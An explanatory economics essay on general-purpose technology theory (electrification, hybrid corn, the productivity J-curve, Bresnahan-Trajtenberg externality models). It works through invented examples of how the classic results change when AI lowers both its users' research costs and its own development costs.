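# General-purpose technology theory when the technology invents its own complements

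## What is a general-purpose technology, and what would it mean for one to invent its own complements?

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving for decades, and that makes its users more productive at inventing. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples. (Economists often shorten the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the AI models of that name.) The idea helps to explain why electricity and computing took decades to show up in the productivity statistics, even though they changed nearly every industry. On the standard account, neither was worth much until its users had made many complementary inventions. People made those inventions, but AI systems now do part of this work, along with part of the research that goes into the next AI systems. It is unclear how much of the older theory still applies.

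Most later work follows the definition in *General Purpose Technologies* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992), which has three parts. First, the technology performs a generic function that a large part of the economy can use. The steam engine and later the electric motor provided continuous rotary motion, and semiconductors provide binary logic. That logic can control the fuel mixture in a car engine, which hardly anyone thought of as a computing problem before chips were cheap. Second, the technology must keep getting better or cheaper. A kilobit of computer memory cost over four dollars in the early 1970s and less than a cent by the early 1990s.

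The remaining part is innovational complementarity, which means that a better general-purpose technology raises the return on its users' research, and their research raises the return on improving the technology. The users are application sectors, which are industries that buy the technology and do their own research to make use of it. In banking, for example, computers made it worthwhile for banks to write software for processing transactions and to change their procedures, and a bank with that software had more reason to buy a better computer.

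Without this last feature, even a widespread invention raises growth only temporarily. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the light bulb as an example. Nearly all work needs light, so productivity rose while light bulbs spread. Once every workshop had them, output per hour stayed at its new level, but its growth fell back to the old rate. The electric dynamo raised growth for longer because factory owners kept finding new uses for it.

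The boundaries of the category are loose. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies*, point out that most technologies have each of the three features to some degree. They found that electricity spread more evenly across industries, while information technology improved far more quickly, its price falling at least 100 times as fast. Some lists of general-purpose technologies now run from the domestication of plants to the internet, and the economic historians David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, worry that history may be too short to hold so many revolutions. Whether a technology fits the label therefore matters less than how strongly it and its users' inventions spur each other, and how long those inventions take.

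### The electric motor

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Belts and pulleys carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts and belts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) gives the fullest account of how electric power replaced this system.

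American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. During the 1890s some of them moved to group drive, in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. A few innovators put a motor on every machine, an arrangement called unit drive, which became the norm only in the 1920s. Motors supplied under 5% of the power capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg put the share at over 80% by 1930.

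Cheaper energy was a small part of the benefit. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but energy made up only about 0.5 to 3% of a product's cost, so even at the top of both ranges the saving was less than 1% of total cost. The larger gains came from redesigning the factory. With no shafts overhead, engineers could arrange machines in the order the work passed through them, run cranes across the whole floor and put in skylights. In 1901 an engineering professor, F. B. Crocker, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. These were enthusiasts reporting on their own factories, and nobody ran a controlled comparison, but the national statistics point the same way.

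Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for. Devine reprints figures for US manufacturing that illustrate it. Between 1909 and 1919, hours worked rose by 25%, capital by 71% and output by 41%. With weights of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, very roughly their shares of income, combined inputs grew by 39%, so total factor productivity rose by only one or two per cent over the decade. Between 1919 and 1929, hours fell by 5% and capital rose by 8%, so combined inputs shrank by about 1%, yet output rose by 64%. Total factor productivity therefore rose by about 65%, or a little over 5% a year.

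David and Wright found the same break, with growth below 1% a year for some three decades and then above 5% a year in the 1920s. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. Besides the motor, they also credit changes in the labor market. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier, and employers had begun to hire more carefully and keep their workers longer. One reason they give for the delay is that it did not pay to scrap a steam-era factory that still worked. The motor's history is therefore better evidence of when the gains arrived than of how much electricity contributed to them.

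### Four kinds of complement

In this literature, a complement is an invention, reorganisation, skill or piece of infrastructure that a technology needs to yield its full value. The electric motor's complements, as described by Devine and by David and Wright, fall into four kinds.

| Kind of complement | What electrified factories needed | Who had to supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Products and software | Machine tools with a motor built in, electric cranes, portable power tools | Equipment makers |
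| Reorganisation of work | Single-storey buildings, with machines in the order of the work | Factory owners and their engineers |
| Skills | Reliable, longer-serving workers who could specialise and use their own judgement | Employers and workers |
| Infrastructure and rules | Large power stations, regional networks, regulation by states instead of towns | Utilities, investors and governments |

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2020) gives a similar list for modern technologies including AI: new processes, products, business models and human capital. The list covers only what a firm invests in for itself, so it excludes power stations and regulation.

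The right-hand column of the table matters as much as the middle one because four different groups had to act, and each had reason to wait for the others. A lathe with its own motor was of little use to a small workshop that could not buy electricity. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their product line to unit drive, but a textbook of 1928 still described the built-in motor as only a trend. Power companies could not build large, efficient stations until they had customers. In 1905 Detroit Edison began lending motors to manufacturers and installing them for free. It also gave engineering advice, because a factory that merely added a motor might gain very little. The formal models of delay start from this kind of mutual dependence.

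### Hybrid corn

Some inventions instead raise productivity by making research itself more productive. The standard example comes from the economist Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957). To make a hybrid, a breeder first self-pollinates corn plants for four or more years, discarding the poor ones, to produce pure "inbred lines". These are weaker than ordinary corn, but crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigour, sometimes well beyond that of the original varieties. In 1918 Donald Jones, at an experiment station in Connecticut, suggested crossing two such crosses with each other, which made the seed practical to produce.

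Hybrids yielded about 15 to 20% more than older varieties, and farmers in Iowa went from planting 6% of their corn acreage with them in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Farmers in the South lagged far behind. Griliches explained that a hybrid suits only the area it was bred for, with its own length of season, insects and diseases. Breeders had "an invention of a method of inventing", and they had to apply the method again in each area. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, later dated the arrival of good hybrids to the early 1930s in the Corn Belt and the mid-1940s in the South. Seed companies had gone first to the areas where they expected the most profit, and the southern experiment stations produced little of importance before then.

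Bresnahan and Trajtenberg saw hybrid corn as closely related to their concept of a general-purpose technology, within agriculture. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019) distinguish general-purpose technologies from methods of inventing. Genetically engineered laboratory mice changed how biologists do research but have no bearing on aerospace, so they are a method of inventing without being general-purpose. Self-driving vehicles might become general-purpose without changing how anyone does research. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern put deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, in both classes. They add that economists poorly understand how such a combination behaves over time.

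More recent assessments also classify AI as a general-purpose technology, with varying confidence. *AI and the Economy* (2026) says outright that AI meets all three conditions. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, the kind that produces text, code and images, is both a general-purpose technology and a method of inventing. Their evidence on research consists largely of patent counts, records of what people ask AI systems to do, and company conference calls that mention AI near words like "research". This is good evidence that AI is used in research, but much weaker evidence of how many more inventions result.

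### When the technology does the inventing

People still had to use the method of inventing hybrid corn to breed varieties for Alabama, and engineers had to redesign factories around the electric motor. An AI system can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft the plan for reorganising an office around it, and carry out some of the research behind its own successor. Baily and colleagues already describe programmers who hand debugging and testing to AI agents, and manufacturers who use deep learning to choose the layout of a production line. Choosing the layout is close to the job that factory engineers did for the motor.

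The idea that a technology invents its own complements can mean that AI does the research of the application sectors, producing the products and reorganisations that make AI useful to a bank or a hospital. It can also mean that AI does research on AI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) stresses the second meaning and holds that no earlier technology could autonomously accelerate its own development. The word "autonomously" is important to that claim, because earlier technologies did aid their own development. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and engineers have designed computer chips on computers for decades. In those cases, however, people had to notice each opportunity and do most of the work of taking it. AI differs in how much of that work it can do. The difference is one of degree and may vary a good deal among the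 four kinds of complement. For example, AI may be able to do more of the work of writing software than of getting a state legislature to change who regulates the power supply.

The gain from automating only some of the work depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose a firm's gain from AI depends equally on two tasks, writing software and retraining staff, and AI makes software ten times as plentiful while retraining stays the same. If σ is 2, the tasks replace each other fairly well, and the gain becomes 4.3 times as large and can keep rising with more software. If σ is 0.5, the gain becomes only 1.8 times as large, and more software can never raise it past 2 times. Whenever σ is below one, every task is essential, and the slow task, which economists call a weak link, limits the total gain.

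There are signs that reorganisation is a task of this sort. Baily and colleagues leave open whether firms will reorganise enough to get the full benefit of generative AI. They cite Bresnahan's observation that firms adopted earlier kinds of AI mostly where they had less reorganising to do, as in companies that were digital from the start. Those earlier systems couldn't do much of the planning, so the observation may understate how much firms can reorganise with AI that can, though planning is only part of carrying out a reorganisation.

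If AI does research on AI, the growth rate might keep rising instead of settling at a higher level. Under exponential growth the rate is constant, so a quantity that doubles every ten years is four times its starting size after 20 years and eight times after 30. A jump in economic growth from 2% a year to 20% would be extraordinary, but growth would still be exponential if the rate then stayed at 20%. Under explosive growth the rate itself keeps rising. Suppose the first doubling takes ten years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to 20 years, even though the doublings never end, so the quantity in the model becomes infinite at year 20. Since nothing real can become infinite, that date is the latest point at which an explosive model can still describe the world, and some limit that the model leaves out, such as energy or materials, must take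 hold before then.

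## Why do the classic models predict slow gains?

The classic models of general-purpose technologies explain why a technology as useful as the electric motor can take decades to pay off. In these models, suppliers and users both do too little research, because part of the benefit goes to others. Building complements also takes people away from ordinary production, and official statistics miss much of what those people make.

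### The supplier and its users

In the model of Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, one supplier makes the general-purpose technology and many application sectors buy it. Take microprocessors and the makers of personal computers. The computer makers choose how far to develop their own product, a level written as T, so as to maximise

π(w, z, T) − C(T).

Here w is the price of a microprocessor and z is its quality. The gross payoff π rises with quality and falls with price, and C(T) is the research cost of reaching level T. Each step costs more than the last, so the computer makers stop when the next step would cost more than it brings in.

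Innovational complementarity is the assumption that raising T adds more to the payoff π when z is higher, or ∂²π/∂z∂T > 0. A faster chip, for example, makes it worthwhile to do research that previously wasn't worth its cost, so the best T rises with z.

The supplier chooses z in a similar way, taking every user's T as given. Its margin on each chip is w − c, where c is the production cost. Its profit is that margin times the number of chips all the application sectors buy, minus the cost of its research. Users with better products buy more chips, and Bresnahan and Trajtenberg assume that their purchases also respond more strongly to chip quality. The supplier's best z therefore rises with the users' T.

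An equilibrium is a pair of levels at which neither side can do better by changing its own level alone. There can be several, because each side's best response rises with the other's level. In an invented example with two equilibria, one supplier and one user split a gain of 8√(zT) equally, and each pays research costs of half the square of its own level. The first equilibrium has both levels at zero. The gain is zero whenever z or T is zero, so neither side has a reason to start research if the other does none. The second has both levels at 2, where each side receives 8, spends 2 and keeps 6.

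If both levels were 4, each side would receive 16, spend 8 and keep 8. But the levels would not stay at 4, because each side pays the full cost of its own research and gets only half the gain. With z at 4, the user does best by cutting T to about 2.5. The supplier then cuts z to about 2.2, and both levels fall back towards 2.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg prove a more general result for arm's-length trade, in which firms buy and sell at a price without agreeing on each other's research. Even in the best equilibrium, the quality of the general-purpose technology and the level of the users' own technology are lower than would maximise the total gain. Fewer sectors also use the technology, which shrinks the supplier's market and gives the supplier another reason to cut back on quality. The proof assumes that the supplier's share of the gains does not grow with quality, an assumption they find plausible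 but do not prove.

### Vertical and horizontal externalities

An externality is an effect of a decision on someone who has no part in making it. The vertical externality is between the supplier and each user, and no price removes it. If the supplier sold chips at cost, users would keep the full return on their own research, but the supplier would earn nothing to pay for better chips. If it could charge each user exactly what the chips were worth to that user, it would have a full incentive to improve them, but users would have no incentive to do research. At any price in between, each side gets only part of the return.

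The horizontal externality runs between users, who may be in different industries and never deal with each other. If a second, identical user joins the example, the supplier earns more from quality, and z settles at about 3.4 instead of 2. The first user's T rises to about 2.4, and it keeps about 8.5 instead of 6. The second user has no reason to count the benefit to others when it sets its research budget, so it spends less than would be best for the whole group.

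For the same reason, one large buyer can spur innovation that benefits other industries too. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg give the example of the US Defense Department, which in the 1950s and 1960s was willing to pay high prices for electronic components well beyond what firms could yet make. It also took on part of the risk by guaranteeing purchases. The Bell telephone system and IBM played a similar role as private buyers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg use these cases as illustrations and did not measure how much other industries gained.

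Contracts could also help. If the supplier and one user signed a binding agreement on how much research each would do, both would do more, and every other user would benefit from the better technology. But each user would therefore rather let the others sign, and a court would struggle to enforce a promise about a technology that nobody has invented yet.

### Why innovation also comes late

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe the outcome of arm's-length trade as "too little, too late" innovation. The delay arises in a version of their model where the supplier and the users take turns innovating, and each turn lasts as long as it takes to develop a new generation of chips or computers. In the early 1990s, for example, computer makers knew that Intel's next processor, the 586, was due in late 1992 and should perform at least twice as well as the 486. They could do some design work in advance,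 but they needed the actual chip to test their machines. Intel made other computer components partly to learn what its next processor should do.

If neither side can forecast the other's next step, each acts as if the other will stay at its current level, and the sequence ends at the low levels of the one-round model. Better forecasts make each step larger and the final levels higher. They also shorten each turn, because one side can start its work before the other has finished. Firms that keep their plans secret therefore slow the whole sequence.

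All of this is theory. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg expected the joint effect of the two sides' research to be strongest early in a technology's life and to fade later. They proposed a regression that could test for this effect but did not run it, partly because it was hard to identify the application sectors and find data on their research.

### Sowing before reaping

That model has no mechanism that makes output fall when a new technology arrives. Helpman and Trajtenberg describe one in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). In their model, each new generation of general-purpose technology prompts investment in complementary inputs, often called components, and affects the economy only once enough compatible components exist. Output and productivity grow slowly or decline in the first phase. Growth picks up in the second phase, and the next generation begins the cycle again.

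Suppose an economy has 100 workers, each of whom makes one unit of goods a year with the old technology. If ten of them spend five years developing components for a new technology, output drops to 90 units a year during that time. Once there are enough components to switch to the new technology, each production worker might make 1.3 units a year. Output then rises to 117 units, even if ten people keep developing components. The initial drop is larger when developing the components takes a larger share of the workforce.

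Helpman and Trajtenberg simulated their model under a wide range of assumptions. They claim only that the history of electrification, and perhaps of computers, "may offer supportive evidence".

There is better evidence that the first phase can be long. *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2019) cites a study in which the productivity benefits of firms' computer investments peaked after about seven years. Companies that install large planning systems almost always spend several times as much on redesigning procedures and training staff as on the hardware and software. Online shopping took longer still, growing from 0.2% of retail sales in 1999 to nearly 10% almost two decades later, after retailers had built new distribution networks and customers had changed their habits.

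### The productivity J-curve

In the example with 100 workers, ten people work for five years and add nothing to the output of goods. If statisticians counted the components as investment goods, valued at what they cost to make, total output would not fall. This gap in the accounts is the starting point for the productivity J-curve of Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Much of what a firm builds to use a new technology is intangible, such as procedures, training and software written for its own use. The accounts include the wages of the people who build these things but leave out most of what they build, so productivity looks too low. Later, when the firm uses this intangible capital to make more goods, statisticians count the extra goods but not the capital that helped produce them, so productivity looks too high.

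The table shows an imaginary firm with 100 workers. Each worker can make one unit of goods or one unit of intangibles a year. Each unit of intangibles adds 0.2 units of goods a year, starting the year after it is made, and never wears out.

| Year | Workers building intangibles | Goods made | Measured productivity | Goods plus new intangibles | Labour plus services of existing intangibles | True productivity |
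|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 90 | 0.90 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 82 | 0.82 | 102 | 102 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 96 | 0.96 | 106 | 106 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 108 | 1.08 | 108 | 108 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 108 | 1.08 | 108 | 108 | 1.00 |

Measured productivity falls by 18% in two years and then rises by about 32% in the next two, which gives the curve its J shape. True total factor productivity never changes. The firm put 40 worker-years into intangibles, an investment that the accounts left out, and now gets eight extra units of goods a year in return.

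For small changes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the error in measured productivity growth, which in slightly different symbols is

measured growth − true growth = a·g(K) − b·g(I).

Here g(K) and g(I) are the growth rates of the hidden capital stock and of hidden investment. The weight a is the yearly services of the hidden stock, and b is the value of new hidden investment, both as shares of measured output. When firms first adopt a technology, hidden investment grows very fast, so the error is negative. When that investment levels off, the stock is still growing, so the error turns positive. The two effects cancel in the long run.

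Because nobody records hidden investment directly, Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from stock prices. An earlier study had found that each dollar of computer capital was associated with about $12 of a firm's market value, with a standard error of $4. They attribute most of the value beyond the dollar itself to complements. On this basis, they estimate that the level of US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure, mostly because of software. The estimate depends heavily on this interpretation of stock prices, and the true adjustment would be smaller if firms with many computers were also valuable because they faced little competition or because investors were too optimistic.

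The general point about the accounts has stronger support. In *Intangible Capital and Measured Productivity*, a study of business cycles, McGrattan (2017) argues that firms invest in intangibles at nearly the rate they invest in buildings and equipment, so changes in measured output understate changes in total output.

Large hidden investment does not by itself produce a J-curve. Each dollar of research and development spending is associated with about two dollars of market value, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that this hidden investment causes almost no error in measured productivity growth, because firms have invested in research at a steady rate for decades. Counting hidden investment also makes the slowdown in US productivity growth after 2004 larger, at least through 2018, so the J-curve does not explain it.

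### Objections to the theory

In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey defend the theory but also detail its critics' objections, including that the definition is too loose. The economic historian Alexander Field objects that a felt-tip pen has many purposes but little economic importance, while the cotton gin was arguably very important despite having only one purpose. Bekar and colleagues reply with a stricter definition of six characteristics, one of which, having no close substitute, rules out the pen. They accept that there will always be borderline cases, but note that economists find it useful to speak of capital-intensive industries without an exact cut-off. Their own list is long enough to include the three-masted sailing ship, partly because they want to study how several general-purpose technologies affect one another.

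Historical tests have given mixed results. In 2004 Moser and Nicholas compared electrical patents with patents in other fields and found that the electrical ones were cited by later patents from a narrower range of industries. They concluded that electricity did not fit the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology. Bekar and colleagues answer that the patent for a television depends on electricity without citing it, and that much of the redesign of factories was never patented. This answers the patent study well, but they also hold that failing to find the six characteristics in a technology does not prove it lacks them, since further research might find them. By that standard it is very hard to show that any widely used technology is not a general-purpose one.

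The objection that matters most for the speed of the gains is that new general-purpose technologies do not always bring a productivity slump. Some studies find that productivity grew slowly and then surged with electricity and information technology, but another finds only modest gains from electricity. Railways, iron steamships and lasers brought no clear slump. Bekar and colleagues reply that a slump is inevitable only in the first models built after Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's, including Helpman and Trajtenberg's. Those models assume that general-purpose technologies arrive one at a time, and that everyone immediately recognises a new one and can predict its value over its whole life.

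In 2011 Carlaw and Lipsey published a model without these assumptions. In it, several general-purpose technologies overlap, and nobody knows in advance how useful each will be. In their simulations, growth doesn't consistently slow down or speed up when a new one arrives, because the effects of technologies at different stages usually cancel out. But if new general-purpose technologies stop arriving, the existing ones run into diminishing returns, and growth slows and eventually ends.

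On this reply, national productivity figures alone can hardly count against the theory, because a new technology may bring a slump, a surge or neither. The laser is more informative. Bekar and colleagues explain that lasers spread through shops, hospitals and observatories without disruption because they fitted into the existing structure of the economy. If that is right, the length of the delay depends on how much users have to change, and a general-purpose technology that needed few new complements could bring gains quickly.

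### The assumptions behind the delay

The classic models produce slow or late gains because of a handful of assumptions:

- The supplier and the users are separate firms that trade at arm's length, so neither counts the other's gains when it sets its research budget.
- They develop new generations in turn, and each can see only part of the other's plans.
- The people who build complements come from the same limited workforce that makes ordinary goods.
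- The technology is of little use until enough complements exist.
- Statisticians leave much of the investment in complements out of output, which makes the early gains look smaller than they are.

The most important assumption is that people in the application sectors invent the complements. In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, a better general-purpose technology raises the reward for reaching a higher technology level T in an application sector, but the cost of the research depends only on T. For example, a faster chip makes a new computer more profitable but no cheaper to design. They mention in a footnote that the cost of inventing "may depend on z as well", where z is the quality of the general-purpose technology, but leave this out because, they write, it does not alter the analysis.

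## What changes in these models when the technology does its users' research?

When AI does part of its users' research, a better AI system also makes that research cheaper. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg set this effect aside in their footnote. To restore it, write an application sector's research cost as C(T, z) instead of C(T), where T is the level of the sector's own technology and z is the quality of the general-purpose technology. The sector then chooses T to maximise

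π(w, z, T) − C(T, z),

where π is still the gross payoff and w the price of the general-purpose technology.

As the footnote says, the direction of the results stays the same. Users still raise T when z rises, and both sides still do too little research. But cheaper research makes users raise T further, and the strength of that response determines whether the two sides settle at a modest level, at a very high one, or not at all.

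The effect also depends on which part of the cost falls. Suppose every new product needs one market survey, however advanced the product is, and AI makes the survey free. Firms that were already developing products have no new reason to make them more advanced, but some sectors that couldn't cover the cost of a survey will start to use the technology, which gives the supplier a larger market. If AI instead lowers the cost of each further step in the design, existing users raise T as well.

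### A worked example

The following extension is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. In the earlier example, the supplier and the user split a gain of 8√(zT), and each settled at a level of 2 and kept 6. If AI of quality z cuts the user's research cost to 1/z of what it was, the user settles at T = 4. The supplier's costs do not change, but it raises z to about 2.5 because a more advanced user gains more from quality. Each side then keeps about 9.5.

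AI developers also use their current systems to build the next ones, so their own research gets cheaper too. Straight-line responses make it easy to see what happens when both costs fall. Let

T = 1 + bz and z = 1 + dT.

Each side would choose a level of 1 if the other's level were zero. The number b is how far the user raises T for each extra unit of quality, and d is how far the supplier raises z for each extra unit of T. Cheaper research for users raises b, and cheaper research for the supplier raises d. Putting the first equation into the second gives z = 1 + d + bdz, so

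z = (1 + d)/(1 − bd).

The table starts from z = 1. In each round, the user responds once and then the supplier does. Neither side forecasts the other's next step.

| Whose research AI makes cheaper | b | d | Final z | Final T | Rounds until z has covered 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| The user's | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Both sides' | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 11 |
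| Both sides', by more | 0.99 | 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 115 |
| Both sides', by more still | 1 | 1 | No finite level | No finite level | – |

Making research cheaper for the user alone raises z from 2 to only 2.7, while making it cheaper for both the user and the supplier raises z to 10. This is because a fraction bd of any improvement in z comes back to the supplier after one round. When b and d are both 0.5, an improvement of 1 leads to a further 0.25, then 0.06, and soon almost nothing. When both are 0.9, it leads to a further 0.81, then 0.66, and the additions shrink slowly.

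When bd is close to 1, small differences in the responses have very large effects. If an economist measured both b and d as 0.9, give or take 0.05, z could end up anywhere from about 7 to about 20.

Stronger responses also lengthen the adjustment. If a round takes two years, the economy in the first row has nearly finished adjusting after four years, while the economy in the third row needs 22 years. The third-row economy is still better off, because its z passes 2 in the first round. If AI also cut each round to two months, 11 rounds would take less than two years. Whether AI shortens the delay therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how cheap the research becomes.

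A model with no finite equilibrium does not necessarily grow explosively. When b = d = 1, z rises by 2 each round, from 1 to 3, 5 and 7. When b = d = 1.1, z eventually grows by about 21% a round, which is exponential growth if every round takes equally long. Growth becomes explosive in this example only if the rounds also keep getting shorter.

Real responses are unlikely to be straight lines. Suppose that T = 1 + 2√z and z = 1 + 2√T. Each curve has a slope of 1 when the other side's level is 1, and straight lines with that slope (b = d = 1) would never meet. But these curves flatten as the levels rise, and both sides settle at about 5.8. One reason to expect flattening is that AI may not be able to do every part of the research. If people must still do work that makes up a fifth of a user's research cost, even a perfect AI system can cut the total by at most 80%.

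Curves that get steeper produce a tipping point. With T = 1 + 0.1z² and z = 1 + 0.1T², both sides settle at about 1.1 if they start low. If something pushed both above about 8.9, they would grow without limit. With such a tipping point, observations from a technology's early years would be little help in predicting what happens later.

### One developer on both sides

Several AI developers also build applications, unlike the supplier in the classic model. OpenAI made ChatGPT as a way to use its own models, and Anthropic sells a coding agent, Claude Code. Baily and colleagues count both products among generative AI's follow-on innovations.

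Joint ownership is worth more when the technology does its users' research. In the example with a gain of 8√(zT), separate firms originally earned 12 together, and a single owner of both sides would have earned 16. Once AI cuts the user's research cost to 1/z, separate firms earn about 19 together, while a single owner would earn about 45 by choosing z = 9.5 and T = 24. The share of the possible gain lost under separate ownership therefore rises from a quarter to more than half. It rises because an independent supplier, which already ignored the user's half of the gain, now also ignores the user's savings on research. These figures assume that the supplier can't charge for those savings, so they probably overstate the loss.

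Joint ownership also helps with a problem typical of research tools. Cockburn and colleagues draw on the economist Suzanne Scotchmer's work on inventions that need several steps before they create any value. The maker of the first step may earn too little when contracts are imperfect and nobody knows what the later steps will produce. A developer that uses its own tool to make the final product doesn't need a contract for the later steps.

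Computers and telephones are a partial precedent. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg describe how IBM and AT&T, while they dominated their markets, could steer their own technology and encourage others to develop complements. After competition weakened both firms, the industry turned to alliances, standards committees and "software 'missionaries'" who promoted a technology to outside programmers. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg thought these substitutes probably left most of the externalities in place.

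A single AI developer would not remove every coordination failure, however. A developer without close rivals can still charge well above cost, and sectors with modest gains from AI will then do without it. Independent firms that build on its models may also hold back research if they expect the developer to copy whatever succeeds. In 2018 Cockburn and colleagues predicted that companies would race to control large datasets and the algorithms for particular applications. They worried that an early entrant could keep rivals out just by holding the data, and suggested policies to encourage sharing.

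Much of what a developer would need to know is also private to its users. A hospital knows its own procedures, records and exceptions, and a developer has to buy that knowledge, collect it or do without. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) uses a survey of about 400 British firms to estimate that investment in data is around 10% of market-sector output, compared with about 4% for software.

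The horizontal externality shrinks only to the extent that the developer builds the applications itself. A developer that built all of them would take into account that better banking software leads to a better model, which in turn benefits hospitals, while an independent bank would still ignore that benefit. If several developers compete, each also ignores how its discoveries affect the others' customers.

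### AI as a method of inventing

Whether users' research costs fall as z rises depends on whether AI is an invention of a method of inventing. Cockburn and colleagues class deep learning as one, and argue that some research tools lower the cost of existing research and also change which problems researchers try to solve. Optical lenses were useful in spectacles, but in microscopes and telescopes they opened whole fields of science. Deep learning might also lower costs and open new fields. The start-up Atomwise, for example, trained neural networks to predict which molecules would be biologically active, so that chemists could test fewer of them. It then applied the same approach to pesticides.

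In "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation", Cockburn, Henderson and Stern sorted AI papers and patents from 1990 to 2015 into robotics, symbolic systems (which follow rules that people write) and learning. They expected robots to displace workers without changing research much, and thought that progress in symbolic systems had stalled. Publications on learning shifted quickly towards applications after 2009. The data show how widely researchers applied learning methods, but not how much the methods helped their research.

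In their 2025 paper, Baily and colleagues add the compound microscope to the light bulb and the dynamo as a third model of how an invention affects growth. The microscope made research itself cheaper, which gives growth a sustained lift. Their 2026 paper lists four ways in which generative AI could do the same:

- Observation: filling in missing or blurred data, such as a telescope image, from patterns in similar data.
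- Analysis: extracting opinions or biases from large collections of text.
- Organisation: replacing some laboratory work with a "digital twin", a computer model of a drug's effects or a factory, so that a project needs fewer institutions.
- Communication: drafting literature reviews, grant applications and slides.

They leave open whether, for the last of these, AI saves time once researchers have checked and edited the drafts. They also point out that earlier machine learning and other information technology already contribute to productivity growth. If that contribution is fading, generative AI must make up for the loss before growth can rise above its recent trend.

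Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, measured how inventing changed at firms that adopted AI. They combined records of when 2,600 listed US companies installed AI products with the 791,040 patents those companies filed between 2011 and 2021, and compared each year's adopters with firms that had not yet adopted. After adoption, firms filed more patents, other inventors cited those patents more often, and each inventor produced more. The increase did not begin before adoption, which makes it less likely that the firms were already improving. Acharya, Shao and Xu also found the increase when they predicted adoption from firms' earlier hiring links with universities strong in AI.

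This is better evidence that AI lowers research costs than counts of AI patents or of companies that mention AI. It also shows people and AI working together, because adopters spent more on research and hired more inventors. Their total factor productivity rose by about 9% relative to non-adopters, partly because productivity fell at the non-adopters. The gains were larger in firms with fewer lines of business, perhaps because their data are more consistent and their staff know the field better. That would fit the view that users' private knowledge is a complement that developers can't easily supply. The patent data end in 2021, so nearly all of this happened before companies had generative AI, and the effects of today's systems may be much larger.

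### How much could it add to growth?

Bontadini and colleagues estimate AI's effect on the whole economy with a two-sector model. The upstream sector produces lasting commercial knowledge, such as software, research results, designs and brands. It includes the people who do this work inside banks and factories. The downstream sector uses the knowledge to make everything else. AI raises total factor productivity upstream, where people and AI systems invent.

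Suppose that AI makes productivity grow x percentage points a year faster upstream than downstream. If s is the upstream sector's share of the economy and L is labour's share of income, output per hour in the long run grows faster by

xs + xs/L.

The first term is the direct effect of higher productivity upstream. The second is the effect of downstream firms using more knowledge as it becomes cheaper. For the United States, Bontadini and colleagues take x = 2.5, s = 0.15 and L = 0.6, which gives 0.375 + 0.625, or one percentage point a year. For Europe, x = 1 and s = 0.10 give about 0.3 points, because the upstream sector is smaller and has improved more slowly.

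The result depends heavily on x. Between 2012 and 2017, total factor productivity grew 2.1 points a year faster in the US software industries than in business as a whole. Between 2017 and 2024, the gap was 4.7 points. Bontadini and colleagues attribute the 2.6-point increase to generative AI, though ChatGPT appeared only near the end of 2022. They apply roughly the same advantage to design, marketing and other kinds of knowledge. If that advantage held only for a sector making up 5% of the economy, about the size of the software industries, the gain would be about a third of a point.

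Their figures for the recent past have a similar weakness, because they cover all software, whether or not it involves AI. Growth in US output per hour rose from 0.8% a year in 2012–2017 to 2.0% in 2017–2024, and making and using software accounted for one percentage point of the later rate. The software industries' own use of software made up about a third of the contribution from using it. That share is the closest available measure of a technology helping to produce itself.

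The comparison with steam is more persuasive. Between 1760 and 1800, making and using steam engines added only about 0.01 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, mainly because the steam industry was so small. Between 1830 and 1860, it added 0.29 points. Software production already makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam-engine production reached only in the 1860s. AI also reaches many users through computers and internet connections they already have. AI is therefore much less delayed by the need to build a new industry from almost nothing, which was one cause of the classic delay. Reorganising the firms that use it may still take a long time, and the model does not show how long the economy needs to reach its new growth rate.

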